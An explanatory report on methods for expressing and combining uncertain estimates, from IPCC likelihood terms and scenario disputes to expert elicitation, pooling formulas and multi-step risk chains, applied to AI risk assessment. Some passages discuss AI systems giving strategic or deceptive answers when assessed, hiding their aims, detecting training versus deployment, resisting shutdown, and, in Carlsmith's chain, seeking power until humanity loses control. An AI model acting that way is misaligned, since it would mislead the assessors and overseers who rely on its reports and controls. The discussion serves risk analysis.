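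Some chapters and reports connect the work of different groups. In the sixth assessment, Working Group I gave new attention to what the IPCC calls "climatic impact-drivers", which are physical conditions that affect society or ecosystems, such as extreme heat. It estimated how these conditions would change and left Working Group II to assess the resulting harm. All three groups contributed to the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming.

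The Synthesis Report comes last and combines the three groups' findings. Work on it starts after the groups have finished, which is too late to ask one of them for a conditional probability that another turns out to need. Most of the integration therefore has to come from the scenarios, which take years to pass through the modelling and impact studies. Work on the scenarios for the sixth assessment began in 2015, and the climate modellers did not finish their runs until 2020, five years into the projected period. Impact studies started later still, so Working Group II could make only limited use of the results.

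### A shared language for uncertainty

The groups also need to mean the same thing by "likely". Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set rules for all three, and the IPCC kept them for the sixth assessment. Authors can express uncertainty in two ways. Confidence runs through five levels from "very low" to "very high". It depends on the evidence, which can be limited, medium or robust, and on whether agreement is low, medium or high. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a range:

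| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against interpreting confidence as a probability and against writing "about as likely as not" when they don't know. If one finding depends on another, authors should rate the cause and the effect separately. The reef projection follows this rule. The IPCC has very high confidence that nearly all reefs die at 2 °C, but this finding doesn't estimate how likely 2 °C is. An assessment body with separate panels could adopt the rule unchanged, because it keeps conditional and marginal probabilities separate.

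The terms work less well as inputs to a calculation. If three independent conditions are each "likely", the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 29% to 100%, so the combination can be unlikely even though each condition is likely. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a narrower range where the evidence allows it. They also ask authors to report on the extreme ends of a distribution. Three years before this advice, the IPCC had left faster ice flow out of its headline range for sea level.

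Readers also misunderstand the terms. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested this since 2009, first on students and others at one American university and then on a national sample. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probability they thought was meant. One group could consult the IPCC's table of terms, while the other saw the numbers inside the sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

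In every sample, people interpreted the probability terms as much closer to 50% than intended, according to Budescu's (2016) summary for the IPCC. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public read "very unlikely" as 41% on average, though the term means less than 10%. Printing the numbers with the terms raised the share of people who read them as intended only from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

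Such errors grow when someone combines findings. Two independent events that are each "very unlikely" have at most a 1% chance of both happening, but a reader who takes each as 41% would get 17%. The experiments tested ordinary readers, and specialists who use the scale at work may do better. It is still safest for panels to exchange findings as numbers, particularly about catastrophes. *Lost in Translation?*, a study of the IPCC's terms in different languages, cites evidence that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is very bad.

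### The 2001 dispute over scenario probabilities

In its 2000 report on emissions scenarios, the IPCC wrote that there was "no single most likely" scenario and assigned no probabilities to any of them. It has kept to this practice with some care. A correction to the IPCC (2021) report changes "low-likelihood scenarios" in a figure caption to "low-likelihood outcomes". The figure concerned how strongly the climate responds to CO2, for which Working Group I does give probabilities. The IPCC rates a response of between 2 and 5 °C for a doubling of CO2 as very likely, so a stronger response is a low-likelihood outcome.

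The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought that governments needed probabilities, which the 2000 report had left out. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider (2001) argued that the first step in combating global warming was to assess how likely it was. He reasoned that officials have to weigh the odds of a danger against its consequences, and will guess the odds if experts don't supply them. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic, who had led the work on the scenarios, and Grubler objected that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make.

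Schneider's prediction about guessing came true that same July. Wigley and Raper (2001) needed probabilities for a projection of warming, and because the IPCC had given none, they treated all 35 of its scenarios as equally likely. Webster (2003) objected that the IPCC had never intended this. Equal weighting has the same weakness as the questionnaires described earlier, because the number of listed outcomes affects the answer. If a modelling team had added five more high-emissions scenarios, the calculated chance of severe warming would have risen even though nothing in the world had changed.

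Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) found in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that people who use emission scenarios still sometimes assume they are equally probable, or pick a few and ignore the rest. The researchers instead asked experts to judge the scenarios' probabilities.

Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection to assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios has merit, because governments are the IPCC's main readers and partly decide what emissions will be. A minister choosing between two energy laws needs to know the warming under each, and a forecast of which law will pass is little help. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise value information that supports decisions that work well across many possible futures. But a city engineer who has to set the height of a sea wall this year cannot control global emissions and has to assume some probabilities for them,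 even if only implicitly.

### The retirement of the highest scenario

The dispute returned over RCP8.5, a scenario named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it projects for 2100. Its developers published it in 2011 as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. Many scientists and journalists came to present it as "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The climate scientists received the emissions figures but not the energy modellers' sense of how extreme they were.

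Percentiles may have added to the confusion. Sarofim and colleagues point out that when a scenario is at the 90th percentile of published scenarios, that doesn't mean there is a 10% chance of higher emissions, because the scenarios weren't designed to be equally likely. Critics later questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, and this year Van Vuuren and colleagues called the newer version of the scenario, SSP5-8.5, implausible. President Trump then claimed that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied that the paper was not its own. The public had mistaken a scenario with no assigned probability for a forecast, and later saw its retirement as a sign that the forecast had failed.

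Sarofim and colleagues produced the kind of estimate Schneider had asked for. They generated 10,000 possible futures for emissions from experts' probabilities for population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output, then ran each with about 1,000 settings of a simple climate model. Emissions in 2100 exceeded those of SSP5-8.5 in only about 3 of the 10,000 futures. But the extra heating passed 8.5 watts per square metre in 0.5% of the roughly ten million runs, more than 15 times as often, because natural sources and sinks of greenhouse gases can increase the heating from a given amount of emissions. By 2150, about 7% of runs passed that level. An energy expert who rejected SSP5-8.5 because its emissions were unlikely would therefore have underestimated the chance of the heating it represents.

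Their median warming for 2100 was 2.8 °C, the same as in the Medium scenario, but their 5% to 95% range ran from 1.7 to 4.2 °C. The range was wider mainly because it included uncertainty about emissions, which a range conditional on one scenario leaves out. They put the chance of staying below 2 °C at 12%, compared with less than 5% if policies are frozen.

The study comes close to an integrated estimate, but it estimates warming and not yet harm. It combined the judgements of one set of experts with a model built by another, without the two having to work as one group. The calculation assumes that emissions and the climate's response are independent. That is reasonable for the physics, but governments might cut emissions faster if the climate proved very sensitive, which would make the hottest results less likely than calculated.

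Van Vuuren and colleagues know of such work and still decline to give probabilities, because the judgements behind them are not widely shared. They do require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. In practice this is a rough probability judgement, but they use it only to decide which scenarios to include, not to compare them.

### The seventh assessment

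The IPCC has kept the same structure for its seventh assessment. Governments agreed the outlines of three separate working group reports in February 2025, and the Synthesis Report will again follow, by late 2029. The scenarios the groups will use have improved in two ways. They start from emissions data for 2023, so less of the projected period should be over by the time impact researchers get the results. Most climate models will also take emissions as inputs instead of CO2 concentrations, so the range of projected warming will include uncertainty about how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb, which the older runs left out.

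### What AI assessment can borrow

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, learn from the IPCC, including its working groups and its standard terms for uncertainty. AI panels could easily adopt these terms, preferably printing the numbers they stand for beside them. They could also rate causes and effects separately and agree on common scenarios before they begin.

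The step from one quantity to the next would be much harder to copy for AI. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records. No comparable law relates investment to AI capability, or capability to harm. AI also lacks a shared variable as good as global temperature. The length of the tasks a system can complete is a candidate, but it does not reflect who has access to the system or how good the defences are.

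Speed is another obstacle. The last set of climate scenarios took five years to pass from the energy modellers through the climate models. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling at least every seven months, it would double more than eight times in that period. AI panels would have to exchange figures within weeks, probably using expert judgement where climate scientists use large models. They also could not safely assume, as the climate scenarios do, that harm has no effect on later developments, because a serious incident could change laws or company policies within months.

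Each side of the 2001 dispute over scenario probabilities is right about a different part of the AI problem. Governments choose the access rules, so estimates conditional on each rule are enough. But the pace of technical progress is mostly outside their control, and readers are likely to guess at its probabilities if an assessment doesn't give them. The *International AI Safety Report* gives none for its three courses of progress. Suppose the chance of some serious harm were 1% in a slowdown, 3% with steady progress and 12% in an acceleration. A reader who weighted the three equally would put the overall chance of harm at 5.3%. An expert who gave an acceleration a 50% chance and a slowdown 10% would put it at 7.3%, and one who gave each of those two a 20% chance would put it at 4.4%.

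## Pooling the judgements of experts on one question

An assessment body that asks three experts on the same panel how likely AI progress is to accelerate will probably get three different answers. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, and pooling combines their probabilities for the same question into one. The body's choices in either step can change the published figure severalfold.

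### From invitation to final estimate

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Experts who accept such an invitation may worry more about AI than those who decline, and no formula can correct for that afterwards.

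Training comes next, because experts on computer networks may never have had to state a probability. A facilitator explains the exact question and sets practice questions with known answers. If an expert gives ten ranges, is "90% sure" of each, and finds that four miss the true value, they learn to give wider ranges.

The experts then make their first estimates in private, so that nobody follows the most senior person. For each quantity in the ransomware study, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to do this up to 50 times and give reasons.

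The experts then discussed their estimates in an online workshop led by superforecasters. Discussion is useful partly because it can expose mistakes and misunderstandings. One expert in the study gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The experts revised their figures privately after the workshop, so no one had to back down in front of colleagues.

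To pool the results, a computer repeatedly picked one of the nine experts at random and drew a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges. This is a form of equal-weight averaging that keeps each expert's figures together, which matters if, for example, the expert who expects the most attackers also expects them to succeed most often.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts were therefore much more willing than others to allow that they might be wrong, although the group could also have been wrong.

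### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi, the oldest of the three main procedures, in the 1950s. A facilitator collects the experts' estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary that includes the arguments for outlying estimates, and asks for revisions until the answers stabilize. The experts don't need to meet. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months.

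The ransomware study used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified Delphi in which the experts talk to each other directly between two rounds of private estimates. The Sheffield method, SHELF, also starts with private judgements, but the experts must then agree on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

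| Procedure | Contact between experts | Source of the final figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, in writing | Formula | Slow, and misunderstandings can survive |
| IDEA | Open discussion between private rounds | Formula | Confident speakers can sway others |
| SHELF | Open discussion | Agreement in the group | Experts may bargain over the number |

SHELF resembles the line-by-line approval of climate summaries and is open to some of the same pressures, though its imaginary observer gives experts a reason to take a minority view seriously without adopting it. Delphi's anonymity would protect experts who can't safely contradict their governments. IDEA is probably the better choice for new and easily misread questions, which are common in AI.

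With any of these procedures, the experts' estimates tend to move closer together. On a measure used by Lorenz and Fritz, the spread among the human experts in the ransomware study fell by about a quarter between rounds. Some of this convergence may be learning and some conformity, and readers can't tell from the final estimates how much is due to each. A body should therefore publish the first-round estimates as well as the final ones.

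### Three formulas and one example

Suppose three experts put the probability of some AI disaster at 1%, 10% and 40%. The simplest formula is the weighted average, also called the linear pool. With weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1:

> P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With equal weights, the result is 17%. The median, or middle value, is 10%.

The second formula uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The geometric mean of odds, which statisticians also call the logarithmic pool, multiplies the experts' odds after raising each to the power of its weight:

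> O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, where o = p / (1 − p)
>
> P = O / (1 + O)

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests thinking of this as an ordinary average of the log odds. In the example, the odds are 0.0101, 0.111 and 0.667. Their product is 0.000748, and its cube root is 0.091, which gives a pooled probability of 8.3%.

Extremising pushes a pooled probability further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1:

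> O′ = O^γ, with γ > 1

With γ = 1.5, the odds of 0.091 become 0.027, and the probability falls to about 2.7%. The justification is that each expert may have only part of the evidence, and someone with all of it would be more certain than any of them. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one model of how experts share information, that a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen it.

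### What each formula keeps and loses

A good formula should return 10% if every expert says 10%. The average, the median and the geometric mean of odds all do. Extremising with an exponent of 1.5 gives 3.6% instead.

When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their pooled probabilities should also add up to 100%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three such events and three experts, each of whom gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The average is 33.3% for every event, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, a total of 97.5%, and the median gives 25% for each, a total of 75%. An analyst can rescale the figures, but then the answer for one event depends on whether the panel was also asked about the other two.

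The average has a different defect. Its result depends on whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose all three experts in the disaster example agree that an incident doubles the odds. If they update first and the analyst then averages, the result is 26%. If the analyst averages first and then doubles the odds, it is 29%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% in either order. Statisticians call this independence from order external Bayesianity.

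| Rule | Result for 1%, 10%, 40% | Keeps a unanimous figure | Exclusive outcomes add to 100% | Same result if shared evidence comes before or after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 17% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Median | 10% | Yes | No | Yes, for an odd number of experts |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.3% | Yes | Only after rescaling | Yes |
| Extremised, γ = 1.5 | 2.7% | No | Only after rescaling | No |

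No pooling formula has every desirable property. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a proof that, with more than two outcomes, only the weighted average both preserves unanimous probabilities and bases an event's pooled probability only on the experts' probabilities for that event. But the weighted average lacks external Bayesianity unless one expert gets all the weight. The logarithmic pool also has the advantage of preserving independence, a property listed in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022). If every expert considers two quantities independent, they are independent in the pooled distribution, whereas an average can create a dependence that no expert believes in.

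An analyst can also choose a formula by asking why the experts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each formula gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct if one of the experts has the right account of the situation and nobody knows which. The geometric mean of odds is correct if the experts are repeating the same evidence. Multiplying the strengths of the experts' evidence is correct if they started from the same probability and each then saw independent evidence.

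In the last case, the pooled probability can fall far outside the range of the experts' estimates. Suppose all three experts started from 1%. The one who still says 1% has learned nothing, while the other two have seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 11 and by 66. Combining that evidence raises the probability to 88%. If all three had started from 50%, the same estimates would give a pooled probability of 0.07%.

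The direction in which to extremise also depends on the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give an average of 30% for tomorrow, they have seen signs of rain, so an analyst should raise the figure, not lower it towards zero. In the disaster example, extremising from a base rate of 1% with an exponent of 1.5 would raise the pooled figure from 8.3% to 21%, whereas the usual formula lowers it to 2.7%. Nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophes, so a panel that extremised its estimate could easily move it in the wrong direction.

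### Why the choice matters most for rare disasters

If three experts say 30%, 50% and 60%, the average is 47% and the geometric mean of odds is 46%, so the choice of method hardly matters. If they say 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%, the average is about 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.1%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the average gives roughly 34,000 expected deaths and the geometric mean of odds gives roughly 1,000. Experts typically disagree this widely about events that have never happened.

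The average depends mostly on the highest estimate, but one very low estimate can sharply reduce the geometric mean of odds. If the expert who said 1% in the first example had said 0.01%, the average would fall only from 17% to 16.7%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 8.3% to 1.9%. If one expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that this sensitivity to low estimates is dangerous, because a decision-maker should care more about the possibility that the expert with the higher figure has a good reason for it.

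The essay's critics raise the opposite problem. One commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look well worth buying. Another commenter simulated experts who look at the same unfolding evidence at different times. Those who look later tend to give more extreme probabilities and deserve more weight, and averaging the log odds did better than averaging the probabilities. The same commenter cites data from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where medians and averaged log odds also did better than averaged probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. These data are good evidence about questions that get an answer, but they include few catastrophes, if any.

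Experts on AI catastrophe mostly read the same published research but disagree about how the world works. This is closer to the case where averaging is correct than to the case where each expert has different evidence. The average therefore seems the best single figure for decisions based on expected harm, provided the panel first checks that the highest estimate doesn't come from misreading the question. Publishing the individual estimates as well would let readers apply a different formula if they prefer one.

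### Weighting experts by their performance

The examples so far gave every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. The experts first answer test questions, called seed variables, whose true values the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across the test questions if the expert is well calibrated.

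Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scores. For N test questions, let sₖ be the share of true values that fell in band k and pₖ the share that should have:

> Calibration: C = probability that a χ² variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)
>
> Information: I = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)
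>
> Weight: proportional to C × I if C is at least α, and otherwise zero

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. In the information score, rₖ is the share of the plausible range that band k covers, so an expert who gives narrow bands around the expected answer scores highly. The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the test questions. The final pool is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

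The table shows three invented experts who have each answered 20 test questions. The information scores are also invented.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Bolder | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0.1% |

The overconfident expert gives the most precise answers, but nine of the 20 true values fall outside the expert's ranges, when only two should. Calibration scores vary by factors of a thousand and information scores by a factor of about two, so in practice an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving precise answers.

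### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. This is a good reason to test experts, although it is harder to show that the weights help.

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from studies up to 2006 and compared performance weights with equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the results using the same questions and formula that had set the weights. Scoring this way favours performance weights. The same caution applies to a result in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), where performance weights did better than equal weights on the original questions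 in 32 of the 33 later studies.

In the best-known criticism, Robert Clemen (2008) doubted that performance weighting's advantage would carry over to new questions. He also objected that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, under which experts can expect to score best by stating what they really believe. His own test used few studies and was inconclusive. The main reply was to split the test questions, set the weights with one part and score the pool on the rest. Cooke discusses several early attempts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013). Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights with 80% of the questions, and performance weighting then had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies.

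This largely answers Clemen's doubt about new questions, although the inventor of the method helped write the reply. But the performance-weighted pools were less well calibrated on new questions than the equally weighted ones, and did better overall because they were about twice as informative. That trade-off may suit a food price forecast but may not suit a forecast of a catastrophe, because a narrower range is more likely to leave out the disaster. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that equal weights also avoid the uncertainty of assigning weights.

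### What could serve as test questions for AI

Test questions should come from the same field as the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator built them from past changes in food prices, which are close relatives of the future changes the experts had to predict. AI offers several possibilities:

- the score of an unreleased model on a known test, which a government testing institute could supply
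- the number of security bugs that a browser maker will fix next month
- the share of hospitals that will install an urgent software update within 30 days
- the number of serious AI incidents that companies will report to a regulator next quarter

Questions about the near future are slower to score than questions about the past, but experts can't remember the answers or look them up.

The worst statistical problem is that many of these answers depend on the pace of AI progress. If progress speeds up, test scores, bug fixes and incidents may all exceed expectations, and this one surprise will make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. The usual calibration score treats the answers as independent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the answers were strongly related. In three real studies from the social sciences,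 he estimates that 18 to 21 test questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of answers has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. A panel on AI would do better to spread its questions across subjects such as law enforcement, hospital security and company spending than to ask about 50 benchmark scores.

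Even good test questions may not identify the people who are best at judging catastrophes. The calibration score checks whether true values fall outside an expert's 5% and 95% marks as often as they should, but a disaster may lie far beyond the 99% mark. Checking small probabilities directly takes a great many questions. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance, another gives each 5%, and none happens. The first expert's forecasts implied an 82% chance of this outcome and the second's 36%, so the result only slightly favours the first. If none of 100 such events happened, the figures would be 37% and 0.6%, which is strong evidence for the first expert. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.5% would take about ten times as many events.

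Some skills probably carry over, such as reading a question carefully and admitting uncertainty. Knowing how quickly hospitals install updates helps in estimating one step of a cyberattack. But it is doubtful that someone with this knowledge will also be good at judging whether an AI system would resist being shut down. A panel could reasonably exclude anyone whose calibration is clearly bad, then use performance weights for ordinary inputs and equal weights for the most speculative ones.

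### Subject experts, forecasters and language models

Subject experts know the mechanisms but are scarce and often untrained in probability. Trained forecasters are practised at estimating probabilities but usually know less about the subject. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought some forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but were unsure whether forecasters could judge, for example, how much an AI system helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. In the ransomware study, the forecasters led the discussion and the specialists gave the estimates, which seems a sensible division of labour.

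A third option is to have large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, act as experts. An analyst gives each simulated expert a professional background, the evidence and the question. Murray and colleagues compared five simulated experts, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI system would help criminals less than a weaker one, although it had been told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

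Lorenz and Fritz tested five models on questions with known answers. They hid the score of one AI agent on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the typical error was about 5 percentage points, and the correlation with the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. But the experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The task was also much easier than estimating the probability of something unprecedented, because the panel could work from similar scores.

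The simulated experts' estimates differed more from those of human experts on questions about the distant future. In a repeat of an earlier study of ice sheets and sea level, both models' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median of 120 millimetres, and their medians for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Human experts are also an imperfect standard because they disagree with each other. In another study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two human panels judging how AI would help with malware differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them.

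Five simulated experts add much less to a pooled estimate than five people do. In the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. A body that uses simulated experts should therefore run several developers' models and treat each model, not each persona, as roughly one opinion. Failed runs can also distort the result when repeated runs are pooled. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) counts a failed run as 50%. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the pooled estimate drops by about 9 percentage points when the probabilities are averaged, and by about 4 when the log odds are averaged.

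The main attraction of a simulated panel is that researchers can easily question it again, whereas a human panel would have to be reconvened. One ransomware question asked only about the size of a payment, but it listed both a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of five simulated experts in each panel misread it and started from the product of the two. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. They also gave GPT-5.1 newer observations of the ice sheets, and its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

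Asking AI systems to estimate the danger of AI is circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may give biased or strategic answers, particularly if they recognise that someone is assessing them. If there is a 10% chance that current systems hide their aims, and the risk of some disaster is 30% if they do and 1% if they don't, the overall risk is 3.9%. An honest system might say 1%, but a deceptive one would have good reason to say the same, so the answer doesn't help distinguish the two cases. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores or sea levels wouldn't rule out deception, because a deceptive system could answer those questions honestly.

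Simulated experts are therefore most useful for the many ordinary inputs to a risk estimate, such as how often companies pay ransoms, and for finding badly worded questions before human experts spend time on them. Humans should estimate how likely AI systems are to deceive or escape control. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust estimates from AI even when they are accurate. This distrust would be a particular problem for an international body, since almost all the leading models come from companies in two countries.

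## Combining estimates from different panels

Pooling turns several answers to one question into a single probability. Separate panels answer different questions, so an assessment body also needs a way to combine their answers. Four methods can do this. One uses a copula, which specifies how quantities with separately estimated ranges vary together.

| Method | What goes in | What the analyst computes | Where it breaks |
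|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One probability per step, assuming the earlier steps have happened | The product | Covers one route to harm, and experts may forget the assumption |
| Bayesian network | A diagram of influences, with conditional probabilities for each variable | Joint probabilities, revised as evidence arrives | Needs many probabilities, and cannot contain loops |
| Copula | Each panel's range for its own quantity, plus the strength of dependence | A joint distribution | Little evidence on how extreme values go together |
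| Several whole models | Complete estimates from different teams | A comparison or a weighted average | Models can share mistakes, and catastrophes offer no track record |

### Chains of conditional probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose formula Murray and colleagues quote, use a simple chain for AI that multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm results if it is misused. A body could assign each probability to a different panel, as in the four-panel example.

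*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses a longer chain, the best known in the field. It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considers can plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy and persuasion. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

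| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
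| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values. Drawing each premise's value at random from a range narrows this spread somewhat, but he notes that it misses some correlations. For example, if controlling AI is harder than he thinks, the third, fourth and fifth premises may all be more likely than he estimated, but independent draws will seldom raise all three at once.

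*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently. One of its claims is that some systems will detect whether they are in training or in use. This claim is closer to being testable than a premise about the fate of humanity, so a panel on capability could assess it.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, about a year after first releasing the report. His note gave only the new total, so readers could not tell which premise he had reconsidered. An assessment body that revises this kind of estimate should publish the new probability for each premise, because a government would respond differently to a revised premise about the technology than to one about people's incentives.

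Some critics think that multiplying probabilities across many stages understates risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He cites a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

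A chain of estimates can give too low a probability because people hesitate to give very high ones for the individual steps. Six steps at 95% each have a joint probability of 74%, but an expert who cautiously lowers each to 80% gets 26%. People may also fail to take the earlier steps into account. A candidate who has passed five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his estimated chance of passing the sixth should rise. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

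Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three premises, which also gave about 5%. This is weak evidence against the objection that a long chain makes its last event look unlikely, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises, and he says the exercise does little to remove framing effects. The objection applies equally to chains that end in safety. If someone lists six safeguards that must all hold to prevent a disaster and gives each 80%, the chance of safety is only 26%. A body could ask some experts to estimate the probability of disaster using a chain of premises and others to estimate the probability of safety the same way, then investigate if the two add up to much less than 100%.

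### Multiplying before or after averaging

When several experts estimate every step, the analyst has to both multiply and average, and the order changes the result. Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1:

> Multiply, then average: (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41
>
> Average, then multiply: (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 × (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25

The difference of 0.16 is the covariance of the experts' answers, which measures how much experts who give a high figure for one step also tend to give a high figure for the other. The difference matters more in longer chains. If the two experts kept the same answers across four steps, multiplying first would give 33% and averaging first would give 6%.

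If one expert's probabilities are right and nobody knows whose, 0.41 is correct. Each expert should start with a weight of 50%, so the first step has a probability of 0.5. If that step happens, it is evidence for the expert who gave it 0.9, whose weight should rise to 90%. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 is 0.41. An analyst who averages first leaves the weights at 50% and uses 0.5 for the second step, which is the same failure to learn from earlier steps that critics of long chains describe.

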